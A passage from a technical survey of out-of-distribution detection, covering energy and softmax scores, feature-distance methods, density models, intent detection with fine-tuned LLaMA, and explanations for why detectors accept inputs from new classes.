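Testing new classes without a change of genre requires known and unknown requests from the same source. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, did this with CLINC150, a collection of requests to an assistant. In the banking domain they treated half of the intents as known and the other half as OOD, and did the same for travel. (These are not the Liu and colleagues who introduced the energy score.)

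They adapted the score to LLaMA, a family of generative language models, as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model to write the name of the correct class after each request.
2. For a new request, take the logits at the position where the answer begins.
3. Keep only the logit for the first token of each class name. If two names start with the same token, rename one before training.
4. Compute MSP or energy from these logits.

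They also tested cosine distance, which compares the model's internal representation of a request with its representations of ID requests. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs with the 7-billion-parameter model. SST-2 is a far-OOD test that uses text from other tasks as OOD data.

| ID data | Fine-tuned | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy | AUROC, cosine | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | FPR95, cosine |
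|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | no | 72.0 | 72.2 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 81.8 | 58.7 |
| Banking | yes | 93.6 | 93.0 | 96.4 | 26.9 | 22.5 | 14.7 |
| Travel | no | 58.4 | 63.7 | 88.7 | 92.1 | 91.2 | 73.8 |
| Travel | yes | 94.2 | 94.8 | 97.8 | 12.1 | 11.2 | 4.9 |
| SST-2 | no | 90.5 | 36.8 | 99.0 | 31.8 | 93.0 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | yes | 94.7 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 29.8 | 18.9 | 0.5 |

Without fine-tuning, energy was nearly useless for detecting OOD text, and on SST-2 it ranked most OOD text above ID text. The model had not learned to answer with class names, so the logits for those names carried little information about the input. Even the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA reached only 54.4% on SST-2.

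After fine-tuning, the energy score detected new intents far better than it detected new classes on ImageNet-OOD. It still accepted more than a fifth of the unknown banking requests, and its AUROC differed from MSP's by less than one point in both domains. Cosine distance had a lower FPR95 than either score in every row, so the logits again lacked information that the representations contained.

These results depend heavily on the model and the amount of training data. In the banking test, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large had an energy AUROC of 71.7%. It tended to label questions about monthly bills as questions about a bank balance, and LLaMA sometimes made this mistake too. LLaMA's energy FPR95 was 34.6% with ten training examples per intent and 65.8% with one. A developer launching an assistant with only a few examples per intent would probably get results closer to these.

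### Detecting an unknown intent from the answer

A language model can also answer "none of these" without a threshold on a score. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) lists the intents and an out-of-scope label in the prompt. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) first runs an ordinary classifier and passes a message to a fine-tuned language model only if the classifier is uncertain. The language model then picks one of the classifier's top candidates or "out of scope". It learns to pick "out of scope" from known requests paired with candidate lists that omit the correct intent. This design saves computation, but if the classifier confidently labels a message with a new intent, the language model never receives it.

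*ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) lets an energy-based model abstain. Each input comes with its own list of options, and the model computes an energy for each option. Ordinary training leaves an arbitrary constant in these energies, which Marín removes by fixing the energy of "no option fits" at zero for every input. The model then chooses an option only if its energy is below about −1.17.

Marín finds that the fixed zero matters less than the training data. With the same encoder and examples, a learned rejection class made as many correct decisions as the fixed zero. A softmax model did far worse, but its training data left out examples where no option fits.

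The main test has 900 requests and support tickets, half of which have no correct option on the list. Hosted language models received "None of these" as an extra option and stated their own confidence. In the table, a confident mistake means choosing an option with at least 90% confidence when none fits. All figures are percentages.

| System | Correct decisions | Confident mistakes |
|---|---|---|
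| ZeroPoint | 53.6 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.3 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.9 | 26.0 |

A system that always abstained would be correct 50% of the time, so none of these results is impressive. ZeroPoint chose an option in 31.8% of the cases where none fitted. The two hosted models were correct about equally often, but a 90% threshold on stated confidence would stop nearly all of one model's mistakes and let through many of the other's. Stated confidence is not an energy score, but it also needs to be calibrated separately for each model. Marín built both ZeroPoint and the benchmark, so an independent test would carry more weight.

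### False answers to familiar questions

Several recent papers use token energies to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a model's output. This task differs from OOD detection because a model can answer a familiar question wrongly, such as by naming Sydney as the capital of Italy, and can also answer an unfamiliar question correctly. Hallucination detection is closer to failure detection, and success at it is not evidence that energy can be used to detect new kinds of input.

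Minut and colleagues use the "spilled energy" zᵢ − Sᵢ₊₁, the difference between a token's logit and the energy score at the next position. They argue that the two quantities should be equal, although training doesn't enforce this. The arbitrary constant can change this difference too, so only experiments can show whether spilled energy is useful.

On an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, spilled energy averaged an AUROC of 73.2% over nine benchmarks, compared with 54.6% for the token's logit alone. Individual results ranged from 47.7% to 93.0%. The ordinary energy over the vocabulary was less stable. On IMDB reviews, its AUROC was 85.6% when Minut and colleagues took the maximum over the answer's tokens and 14.4% when they took the minimum. The two figures add to 100% for every model they tested, which suggests the two rules rank the same values in opposite directions. On another benchmark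 the minimum worked far better, so a developer would need labelled examples to choose between the two rules.

Spilled energy also raises false alarms on punctuation and the first words of sentences, where many continuations are plausible. Minut and colleagues therefore score only the tokens that contain the answer. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) uses the distribution of entropies across all tokens, because an average loses the distribution's shape and extremes. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) group answers by meaning and compute energies from the logits. They report that this works better than a similar method based on probabilities.

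### Source code

Classifiers of computer programs have the same problem with unknown classes. In *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code*, Bui and Yu (2021) apply the two-margin energy loss from image classification to these classifiers, using unlabelled code as auxiliary outliers. They report that the energy score performs much better than MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score.

The candidate margins are listed in the same swapped order as in the 2020 energy paper, so anyone reproducing the work should check the margins in the code first.

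## Why inputs from new classes can score as familiar

Energy-based detectors accept many inputs from new classes, in both photographs and text. This can happen because the network computes nearly the same features for the new input as for a known class, or because the features differ but the score does not reflect the difference. A better score can solve only the second problem, since the first requires a different network.

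### Features that separate only the known classes

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they gave it photographs of dogs, the dogs' penultimate-layer features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis score, which measures distance from the class averages, reached an AUROC of only 53.7%.

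Inputs from new classes can score as familiar because training rewards only features that separate the known classes. Fur, legs or a face are enough to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks, and dogs have all of these. If the network extracts the same features from a dog as from a cat, it gives both the same logits, so their MSP, max-logit and energy scores are also the same.

Inputs from a new class can score as familiar even when the class does not resemble a known one. Li and colleagues also trained a LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, to separate cars from trucks. It labelled clear photographs of dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. Both experiments use very few classes, though, and a network with a thousand classes has to learn many more features.

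### What an oracle can find in the features

Li and colleagues measured the overlap in larger networks, using two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. For each network and OOD set, they trained a linear classifier on the network's features for labelled ID and OOD images, then tested it on held-out images. They call this classifier an oracle because an ordinary detector never receives labelled OOD examples. Even with these examples, the oracle could not cleanly separate ID images from the more difficult OOD sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error, one minus the oracle's AUROC, irreducible.

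It is called irreducible because MSP, energy and the Mahalanobis score are all functions of the penultimate features h, so two images with the same h must get the same score. Let p_in(h) and p_out(h) be the distributions of the features for ID and OOD images. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no function of h can rank the images better than the ratio p_in(h)/p_out(h), so the AUROC of the exact ratio is an upper limit for all such scores. If the two distributions are identical, every such score has an AUROC of 50%. The limit does not apply to methods that use earlier layers or, like ODIN, alter the image first.

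A linear oracle may fall short of this limit. Suppose a single feature h is −3 and +3 for two known classes and 0 for a new class. A linear classifier gets an AUROC of 50%, because the new class lies between the known ones. But if the two logits are h and −h, the energy score is 3.00 for the known classes and 0.69 for the new one, which separates them perfectly. The oracle's AUROC is therefore a lower bound on what the features allow, and some of the "irreducible" error may be avoidable. Li and colleagues describe the oracle as a proxy for the best possible performance.

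*Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022) used a random forest of 1,000 decision trees as a non-linear oracle. The known and new classes came from the same dataset, and the network was a ResNet-34. Garrepalli also trained a second network on all the classes, known and new, to see how much detection would improve with better features. The table gives AUROC in per cent for the better of two versions of the oracle.

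| Detector | CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 new classes | CIFAR-100, 80 known and 20 new classes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.4 | 67.5 |
| Max-logit | 77.6 | 71.7 |
| Oracle, same features | 90.5 | 80.3 |
| Oracle, features trained on all classes | 98.7 | 82.2 |

On CIFAR-10, max-logit is 22.4 points short of perfect. The oracle recovers 12.9 of them from the same features, and features trained on all the classes recover another 8.2. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding gains are only 8.6 and 1.9 points. Most of the remaining error there is probably due to a weak network, which classified about 56% of images from known classes correctly. On both datasets, the original features contain information about new classes that max-logit does not use.

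Finding that information without OOD examples is difficult. Li and colleagues reduced the features to principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and chose the number of components that worked best for each OOD set. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the number chosen for one OOD set did not work well for others. On one vision transformer, keeping 32 components improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but worsened detection of textures and nature photographs.

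### Doubt about the label and doubt about membership

Even with good features, a score based on the classifier's uncertainty can fail, because the classifier can have high confidence in its label for an image from a new class and low confidence when the image belongs to a class it was trained on.

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, such as a keyboard next to a coffee mug, but the dataset gives each photograph only one label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs. The classifiers' predictions were much less certain for them than for other ID images, and the detector separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In principle, this should affect energy less than MSP, since several high logits raise the energy score but lower the largest probability, but Li and colleagues report the problem for logit-based scores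 in general.

Scores for images in the "striped" class of the Textures dataset largely overlapped with those for ImageNet photographs, and every logit-based method performed at about chance level in telling them apart. Some of the striped images may have been correctly accepted as familiar, however, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found a zebra, a known ImageNet class, among them.

Across 14 ImageNet models and three OOD sets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and max-logit, energy and entropy also averaged above 60%. On average, each detector accepted most OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. These averages do not distinguish errors caused by confident labelling of distinguishable features from errors caused by overlapping features.

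A more refined approach separates uncertainty caused by an ambiguous input from **epistemic uncertainty**, which is caused by limited training data. Developers can estimate epistemic uncertainty by comparing the predictions of several networks that all fit the data. Li and colleagues object that these networks converge as the training set grows, so their disagreement disappears even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They tested this on a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks with a Bayesian last layer, which represents many plausible sets of weights. With more training data, its detection performance fell towards that of a single ordinary network.

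### Logits far from the training data

Cross-entropy constrains the logits only at the training inputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) examines how the logits behave elsewhere in a ReLU network, whose hidden units compute max(0, t). Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

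Now multiply an input x by a growing number β. The points βx lie on a ray from the origin, and Hein and colleagues prove that beyond some value of β the ray stays in one region. From there on, each logit follows a straight line:

zₖ(βx) = β · mₖ + aₖ

The slope mₖ and the offset aₖ no longer change. The logit of the class with the largest slope exceeds the others by a growing margin, so that class's softmax probability tends to 1. The proof covers almost every direction, provided no two classes have the same linear coefficients in the region.

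The theorem is about softmax, but the same formula gives the energy score. For large β, the class with the largest slope dominates the sum, so the score is approximately β · m_max + a_max. There are three cases:

- If m_max is positive, the energy score grows without limit.
- If m_max is zero, the score levels off.
- If m_max is negative, the score falls without limit, and an energy detector eventually rejects the input although MSP tends to 1.

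For example, with slopes of −1 and −2 and no offsets, the logits at β = 10 are −10 and −20. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.99995, while the energy score is about −10.

The third case should be rare in a network trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and weight decay. This training keeps the average logit near zero for every input, so the slopes also average about zero, and the largest slope is positive unless all of them are close to zero. In such a network, the energy score grows without limit in almost every direction.

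Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) report a result consistent with this in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*. They gave a CIFAR-10 classifier inputs without scaling their values to the usual range from 0 to 1. With ID as the positive class, the AUPR of its energy score was 30.69%, which is the lowest value possible with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs (1 − ln 2). The detector apparently gave every unscaled input a higher score than every CIFAR-10 image.

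Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values normally have fixed limits. It is more relevant to raw sensor readings, or to a system that skips the scaling step by mistake. The theorem shows only that nothing makes the logits fall with distance from the training data, and does not explain why an ordinary photograph of a new class scores highly. In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training points. Far from all of these points, the logits approach zero and every class gets a probability of about 1/K.

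### Missing familiar features

Max-logit and energy scores can detect new classes, which is puzzling if nothing lowers the logits away from the data. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that these scores mainly detect the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. Each logit is a weighted sum of features, many of which respond to some pattern in the image. An object from a new class usually activates fewer of the features that support a known class, so its largest logit is lower.

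A made-up example shows when this works and when it fails. Suppose the cat logit is the sum of four features, for fur, pointed ears, eyes and whiskers, and the other logits are so low that the energy score is almost the same as the cat logit:

| Image | Fur | Ears | Eyes | Whiskers | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Photograph of a dog | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
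| Sketch of a cat | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

A threshold of 3.5 rejects the dog but also the sketch, and any threshold that accepts the sketch also accepts the dog. The dog's long muzzle does not affect the score because the network has no feature for it. On this account, the energy score is low for renditions of known objects for the same reason it is low for many new objects.

Dietterich and Guyer support the hypothesis with measurements from a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. For each image, they counted the penultimate-layer features with an activation above 1, and found about 10 on average for the known classes and about 6 for the other four. Earlier studies also found that the feature vectors of new classes are shorter and lie closer to the centre of the feature space.

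The missing features should describe the object, not its background. Dietterich and Guyer tested this on PASCAL VOC, a dataset that marks the outline of each object:

1. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including birds, boats and dogs, and held out seven others, including cats, cars and sofas.
2. In images of the known classes, they blurred the object and left the background unchanged. A feature whose activation fell on average responds to the presence of something in the object. A feature whose activation rose responds to its absence.
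3. They grouped the features by this response and by whether their weight for the class was positive or negative.
4. For each image of a new class, they measured how much each group lowered the largest logit, compared with the average for known images of the predicted class.

In the image with the lowest max-logit, features that respond to presence and have a positive weight lowered the logit by 6.23, and features that respond to absence and have a negative weight lowered it by 1.11. The other two groups together accounted for only 0.18. The logit therefore fell almost entirely because support for the class was missing, rather than because the image contained evidence against it.

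The first group of features produced nearly all the variation in the score across the 857 images of new classes. In the images that scored as most familiar, these features were more active than in an average image of the predicted class. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this high-confidence confusion of new classes with similar known ones the "familiarity trap".

The blurring test is limited because it leaves the object's outline visible, so features that respond only to the outline count as unrelated to the object. The experiment also used only one split of the PASCAL classes. But the hypothesis fits Garrepalli's results, since a score that only adds up support for known classes can miss other differences in the features.

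### Networks trained on one kind of image

If every training image is a chest X-ray, recognising that an image is an X-ray does not help the network distinguish diseases, so training does not encourage it to keep this information. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that this is why classifiers trained on a single domain, such as medical or satellite images, can accept images from completely different domains.

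They divide the input x into class features x_y, which identify the disease, and domain features x_d, which identify the image as an X-ray. The two are independent of each other. The network turns x into a representation z by minimising

L = I(x; z) − β · I(z; y)

Here I is mutual information (how much information one variable gives about another), y is the class label, and β balances the two terms. The first term penalises stored information, and the second rewards information about the label. Domain features do not help to predict the class in the training data, so storing them raises the first term without improving the second. At the minimum, therefore, I(x_d; z) = 0, meaning the representation contains no information about the domain.

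The proof depends on the penalty for stored information, which ordinary cross-entropy does not include. Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may compress their inputs less than this, and they extend the analysis to partial collapse. Their measurements also point to partial collapse:

| Detector | FPR95, other domains | FPR95, new classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 fine-tuned on one domain | 38.9 | 61.8 |
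| Nearest neighbour on pretrained features, no fine-tuning | 0.9 | 79.7 |

A score unrelated to the input would have an FPR95 of 95%, so the fine-tuned network must have kept some information that separates the domains. It still did far worse than the pretrained features on images from other domains. It did better than them on new classes within the domain, because fine-tuning had taught it features specific to that domain. Yang, Kar and colleagues therefore propose first using the pretrained features to reject images from other domains, then using the fine-tuned network to look for new classes among the remaining images.

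Shah's apple-leaf classifier only partly fits this account. It accepted almost every photograph of a car, but its feature distances showed that its features still held much of the information needed to reject flowers after training.

### Would a true density model escape?

All these explanations concern networks trained to classify. Some models of the density p(x) fail in the same way, although they might be expected to avoid the problem because they have to describe the training inputs themselves. Elflein and colleagues report that Nalisnick and colleagues found this failure in normalising flows, networks that compute an exact density through a chain of reversible steps. The flows tended to give OOD images a higher density than ID images.

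Elflein and colleagues tested whether energy-based models do better when they are trained to fit the input density. They compared three training methods with a normalising flow and with the energy score of an ordinary classifier. Averaged over all tests, the trained energy-based models improved on the classifier's AUPR by 36% to 63% in relative terms. Compared with the flow, they ranged from 4% worse to 12% better.

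The average combines very different results for tabular data and images. On two tabular datasets, with 18 and 49 numbers per example, Elflein and colleagues held out one or two classes as OOD data. The classifier's energy score had an AUPR of about 33% on both, while the flow reached 99.5% and 94.4%. On CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the classifier's energy score was the highest of all the methods, at 62.8%, while the flow reached 58.3%. Density models can therefore detect new classes in small tables, but in this study they did not detect them reliably in photographs.

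Elflein and colleagues suspect that density models of images learn general properties, such as smoothness, that all natural photographs share. Two further experiments support this:

- When they trained the energy-based models on a classifier's features instead of pixels, AUPR on natural OOD images rose by about 50% in relative terms for CIFAR-10.
- When they forced the network to compress its features to a fifth of their size after each block, it rose by 15% to 20%.

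Adding a classification loss improved detection on most datasets, but on CIFAR-10 the change ranged from an 11% drop to a 7% gain. It also made noise and other artificial inputs harder to detect. Giving this loss more weight made the estimated density grow exponentially in regions far from the data, much as in the ReLU argument.

*Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) also fits an energy-based model to a trained classifier's features. It reports results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that match or exceed those of strong methods such as nearest-neighbour distance. But a density over features cannot separate dogs from cats if their features overlap.

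### When a better density detects worse

Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which would apply even to a perfect density model. The odds that an input x is OOD are proportional to

p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)

A density model estimates only the denominator. In their example, ID inputs are single numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD inputs come from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model is a third bell curve of the same width, centred on μ. Setting μ = 0 fits the ID data best, but detection is best when μ is far below zero, because the model's density then falls steadily as x increases. The calculated AUROC is 85.5% for the correct density and 92.1% for the one with μ far below zero.

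The wrong model has the higher AUROC only because the OOD inputs are on the right. If they were centred on −2 instead, its AUROC would be 7.9%, while the correct density would still reach 85.5%. A developer who does not know where unfamiliar inputs will fall has good reason to prefer the correct density.

The same conflict appears in real networks. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per ImageNet class to the features of a ResNet-50, as the Mahalanobis score does. They then replaced the measured covariance step by step with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary together. The fit to ID data worsened at each step, while the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose. With normalising flows trained on photographs of faces, detection of CIFAR-10 images first improved as the fit improved, then declined.

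Density also depends on how the data are represented. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its density is the same everywhere, but the density of y = x² is highest near 0, even though x and y carry the same information. A density detector would score all values of x equally but would score values of y near 0 as more familiar than the rest. The ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x | ID) is the same in both representations, because changing from x to y multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

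A density model can also fail as a detector because it captures fine detail. Suppose the training data has equal numbers of dogs and cats, divided evenly among 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. A model that captures the frequency of each breed gives a typical dog one hundredth the probability of a typical cat. Every dog then looks unusual, even if the detector is meant to find animals that are neither dogs nor cats.

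### How serious the misspecification is

Li and colleagues conclude that detecting OOD inputs with classifiers trained only on ID data is "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix". Such a classifier can measure how uncertain the label is or how far apart features are, but neither is the probability that an input comes from another distribution.

Still, the detectors often work. In OpenOOD's tests, energy usually ranked far-OOD images below ID images, and on a fine-tuned LLaMA it detected most new banking and travel intents. A score can be useful even if it only correlates with the right quantity. Under the familiarity hypothesis, this correlation should arise because objects from new classes usually lack some of the features that support a known class.

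The criticism applies beyond classifiers. Calculating the odds that an input is OOD requires p(x | OOD), which cannot be estimated from ID data, so every method trained only on ID data has to make an assumption about OOD inputs. If the assumption is that they are spread evenly over the input space, for example, ranking by the odds is the same as ranking by ID density. Training on outliers replaces that assumption with examples, which may be unrepresentative.

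Li and colleagues' argument therefore better supports a warning that these detectors offer no guarantee than a claim that they are useless. The correlation is least reliable when the classifier has few classes or when a new class shares most of its features with a known one. Either problem can occur even when the classifier is accurate on the known classes. The network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate, and its failure became visible only when Li and colleagues showed it dogs.

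## What to use when the energy score fails

If an energy detector accepts too many inputs it should reject, a developer can change the score, change the features it uses, or switch to a different method. The right choice depends first on whether the detector should catch the classifier's errors or inputs from new classes.

### Catching the classifier's own errors

For failure detection, plain MSP is the first score to try. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it led on ordinary photographs and renditions, and it was also the best of nine scores on corrupted photographs and sketches. Its AUROC was 80.8% on corrupted photographs, compared with 75.5% for energy, and 76.8% on sketches, compared with 70.9% for energy.

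A broader comparison supports the same starting point. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) ranks 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network, and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. Its main metric, AUGRC, is the share of inputs that the detector accepts but the classifier gets wrong, averaged over all thresholds. For each setting, the paper identifies the group of scores that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best one. For misclassified ID images, MSP and GEN, a score based on a generalised form of entropy, dominated these groups on both networks.

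### Distances in feature space

The logits may have lost the information needed to detect new classes. *CORE* (2026) points out that logits depend only on the part of the features that lines up with the last layer's weights. A ten-class network with 512 features has ten weight vectors, so its features can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any logit. Distance scores use all of these directions.

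The **Mahalanobis score** compares the features h with each class average μ_c:

s(x) = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how the training features spread around their class averages. Its inverse gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input 2 units from the class average along the first feature scores −(2/2)² = −1, and one 2 units away along the second scores −(2/0.5)² = −16.

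The **nearest-neighbour score** makes no assumption about the shape of a class. The developer stores the features of every training image, usually scaled to length one. The score for a new input is minus the distance from its features to the k-th nearest stored vector. For ImageNet, this means searching 1.28 million vectors, which take up about 10 gigabytes with a ResNet-50 (2,048 features per image).

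Both scores have weaknesses when there are many features. *CORE* notes that the covariance matrix can collapse, which makes the Mahalanobis distance unreliable. Nearest-neighbour search suffers from hubness, where a few stored vectors become the nearest neighbours of many inputs, so an OOD input can appear close to the training data.

The 2020 tests by Liu and colleagues show how much the choice of OOD data matters. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, FPR95 in per cent was as follows:

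| OOD data | Mahalanobis | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 15.00 | 52.79 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 12.89 | 35.59 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 68.57 | 40.14 |
| LSUN, cropped (scenes) | 39.22 | 8.26 |
| LSUN, resized (scenes) | 42.62 | 27.58 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 44.18 | 33.68 |

Mahalanobis did far better than energy on textures and house numbers but worse on all four collections of scenes. On average, it beat energy with CIFAR-100 as ID data (FPR95 of 54.04% against 73.60%) but did much worse on ImageNet-OOD (AUROC of 64.8% against 79.9%). These tests used different networks and metrics, but a developer who chose Mahalanobis for its CIFAR-100 results would have got poor detection on ImageNet.

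Part of the problem on ImageNet seems to be that the feature vectors vary in length. Maha++, a variant, scales them to a common length before computing the distance. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's ImageNet tests, Maha++ was the best score in 34% of comparisons, and the original was best in 6%. On their smaller datasets, Maha++ also usually beat the original but rarely reached the leading group.

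### Combining features and logits

**ViM** (virtual-logit matching) adds a distance-like term to the energy score. It finds the main directions in which the training features vary and measures the length of the remainder r, the part of a new input's features outside those directions. A constant α brings this length to the scale of the logits, and the result serves as the logit of an extra "unknown" class. Ranking inputs by the softmax probability of that class, from lowest to highest, is the same as ranking them from most to least familiar by

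energy score − α · ‖r‖

Suppose two images have the same logits, (6, 1, 0), and therefore the same energy score, 6.01. ViM subtracts α · ‖r‖ from that score. If α · ‖r‖ is 3 for one image and 7.5 for the other, their ViM scores are 3.01 and −1.49, and a threshold can separate them. But if the features of a new class lie within the main directions, r is small and the ViM score is almost the same as the energy score. This may be why ViM did slightly better than energy on OpenImage-O but not on ImageNet-OOD.

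Li and colleagues tested whether logits and features fail on different inputs, which would make combining them worthwhile. Their baseline, Hybrid-Add, puts MSP and the Mahalanobis score on a common scale and adds them. The sum beat both individual scores on Textures for some networks. It had no clear advantage on iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, and ViM did not consistently beat the individual scores either. Combining scores cannot help where the features of known and new classes coincide, because both scores then fail on the same inputs.

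A more favourable result comes from semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026), in *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, combine energy with the ratio

NECO = ‖P(h − μ)‖ / ‖h − μ‖

Here μ is the average feature vector, and P projects onto the main directions of the training features. The ratio is near 1 when a pixel's features deviate from the average only in those directions. It ignores the size of the deviation, so it can miss a pixel with weak evidence for every class. Energy can supply that information. The method standardises both scores on ID data, then weights NECO by 0.6 and energy by 0.4.

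On miniMUAD, a dataset of driving scenes, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.828 for NECO and 0.817 for energy. It put about a fifth fewer pairs of known and unknown pixels in the wrong order than energy did. An ensemble of several networks had a lower AUROC, 0.812, but worked better at thresholds that catch nearly all unknown pixels, which a vehicle may need to use. These results are weak evidence for general use because they come from one small dataset with limited changes in weather and lighting.

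*TriScore* combines its class-centred energy with two other signals:

- **Fragility** estimates how small a change in the late features would remove the prediction's lead. It divides the gap between the largest logit and the average of the next four by the gap's sensitivity to the features. A gap of 2 with a sensitivity of 4 gives a distance of 0.5, so the prediction is more fragile than one with the same gap and a sensitivity of 1.
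- **Consistency** compares the class probabilities for the original image with those for a mirrored and a slightly cropped copy.

All three are standardised on ID data, and the most unusual signal for a given image gets the most weight.

*TriScore* is meant to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier fail. Over ten kinds of attack, it had the highest average AUROC of 16 detectors on each of four networks, ranging from 62.1% to 72.0%, compared with 54.6% to 70.3% for energy. The attacks were non-adaptive, meaning they targeted the classifier without trying to fool the detector. By the paper's own account, *TriScore* is not robust to attackers who try to fool it, so these results are weak evidence of security against an attacker who knows about the detector.

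On ordinary OOD images, *TriScore* averaged 82.7%, behind seven of the 15 other methods. GEN averaged 86.2% using only the logits, whereas *TriScore* needs three forward and three backward passes per image. A developer who is not worried about attacks has little reason to use *TriScore*.

### The ranking depends on the network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also compared the scores on OOD images, which they sorted into near, middle and far groups using distances between CLIP vectors. The scores that appeared most consistently in the leading groups were these:

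| Images to reject | VGG-13, trained from scratch | Vision transformer, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified ID images | MSP, GEN | MSP, GEN |
| Near-OOD | energy, max-logit | no clear winner |
| Middle group | CTM, fDBD, energy | kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

CTM compares the direction of an input's features with the directions of the known classes, and fDBD measures how far the features lie from the classifier's decision boundaries. NNGuide combines energy with similarity to the nearest training features. Reconstruction error and the residual, like the second term of ViM, measure the part of the features outside the main directions of the training data. pNML works from the classifier's output.

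Energy is therefore still a good choice for near-OOD images on these convolutional networks. But the OOD images came from collections such as SVHN, Textures and LSUN, so even the "near" images were not new classes photographed in the same way as the known ones. The transformer differed from VGG-13 in pretraining as well as architecture, and the table doesn't show which difference changed the ranking.

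The researchers relate the ranking to **neural collapse**. Late in training, the features of each class tend to gather tightly around their average, and the averages line up with the last layer's weights. The VGG-13 networks showed this pattern strongly and the fine-tuned transformers only weakly. Scores based on class averages or decision boundaries did better under strong collapse.

Measurements of collapse need only training data, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used them to predict a shortlist of good scores for a new network. They learned the relationship on VGG-13 and applied it to ResNet-18. Compared with CTM, the strongest fixed choice, the best score on each shortlist reduced the average AUGRC gap to the best available score by 55% for near-OOD, 75% for the middle group and 80% for far-OOD.

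However, the shortlists held about eight of the 22 scores, and the comparison assumes that the developer then picks the best of them. Even random shortlists of the same length reduced the gap by 30%, 61% and 44%. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones. Most developers will still need some OOD examples to choose a score.

### Pretraining and scale

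Training on more varied data gives a network more features that might distinguish a new class. Li and colleagues studied this effect in twelve networks, up to a ViT-G/14 pretrained on internet-scale data with DINOv2, a method for learning without labels. Even with that network, their linear oracle had an error above 5% on ImageNet-OOD, though a more flexible score might reduce that error.

It is a bigger problem in practice that ordinary detectors fall short of the oracle. Six scores were compared, including energy, Mahalanobis and ViM, and even the best performed worse than the oracle at every network size. Using OOD examples to choose the feature directions for the Mahalanobis score closed much of the gap. For a developer who already has a large pretrained network, a modest set of real OOD examples may help more than a larger network.

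Pretraining can also inflate benchmark scores. For example, a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K has already been trained on the "new" classes of ImageNet-OOD. This advantage carries over to a deployed system only if the unknown inputs it receives also resemble something in the pretraining data.

In *Geometry over Density*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) reuse a single pretrained diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, for unrelated tasks. For each image, they record how large the model's noise predictions are and how quickly they change as the noise increases, then compare these two numbers with those of about 100 familiar images. They call the numbers energies, but these are not computed from logits. The average AUROC was 93.7% over 12 pairs of datasets. In most pairs, the two datasets look very different, such as faces and house numbers. The AUROC for telling CIFAR-10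 from CIFAR-100 was only 54.7%. The method suits a developer who has few images and expects inputs from another domain, but it does not work well for detecting new classes that look like the old ones.

### Classes named in words

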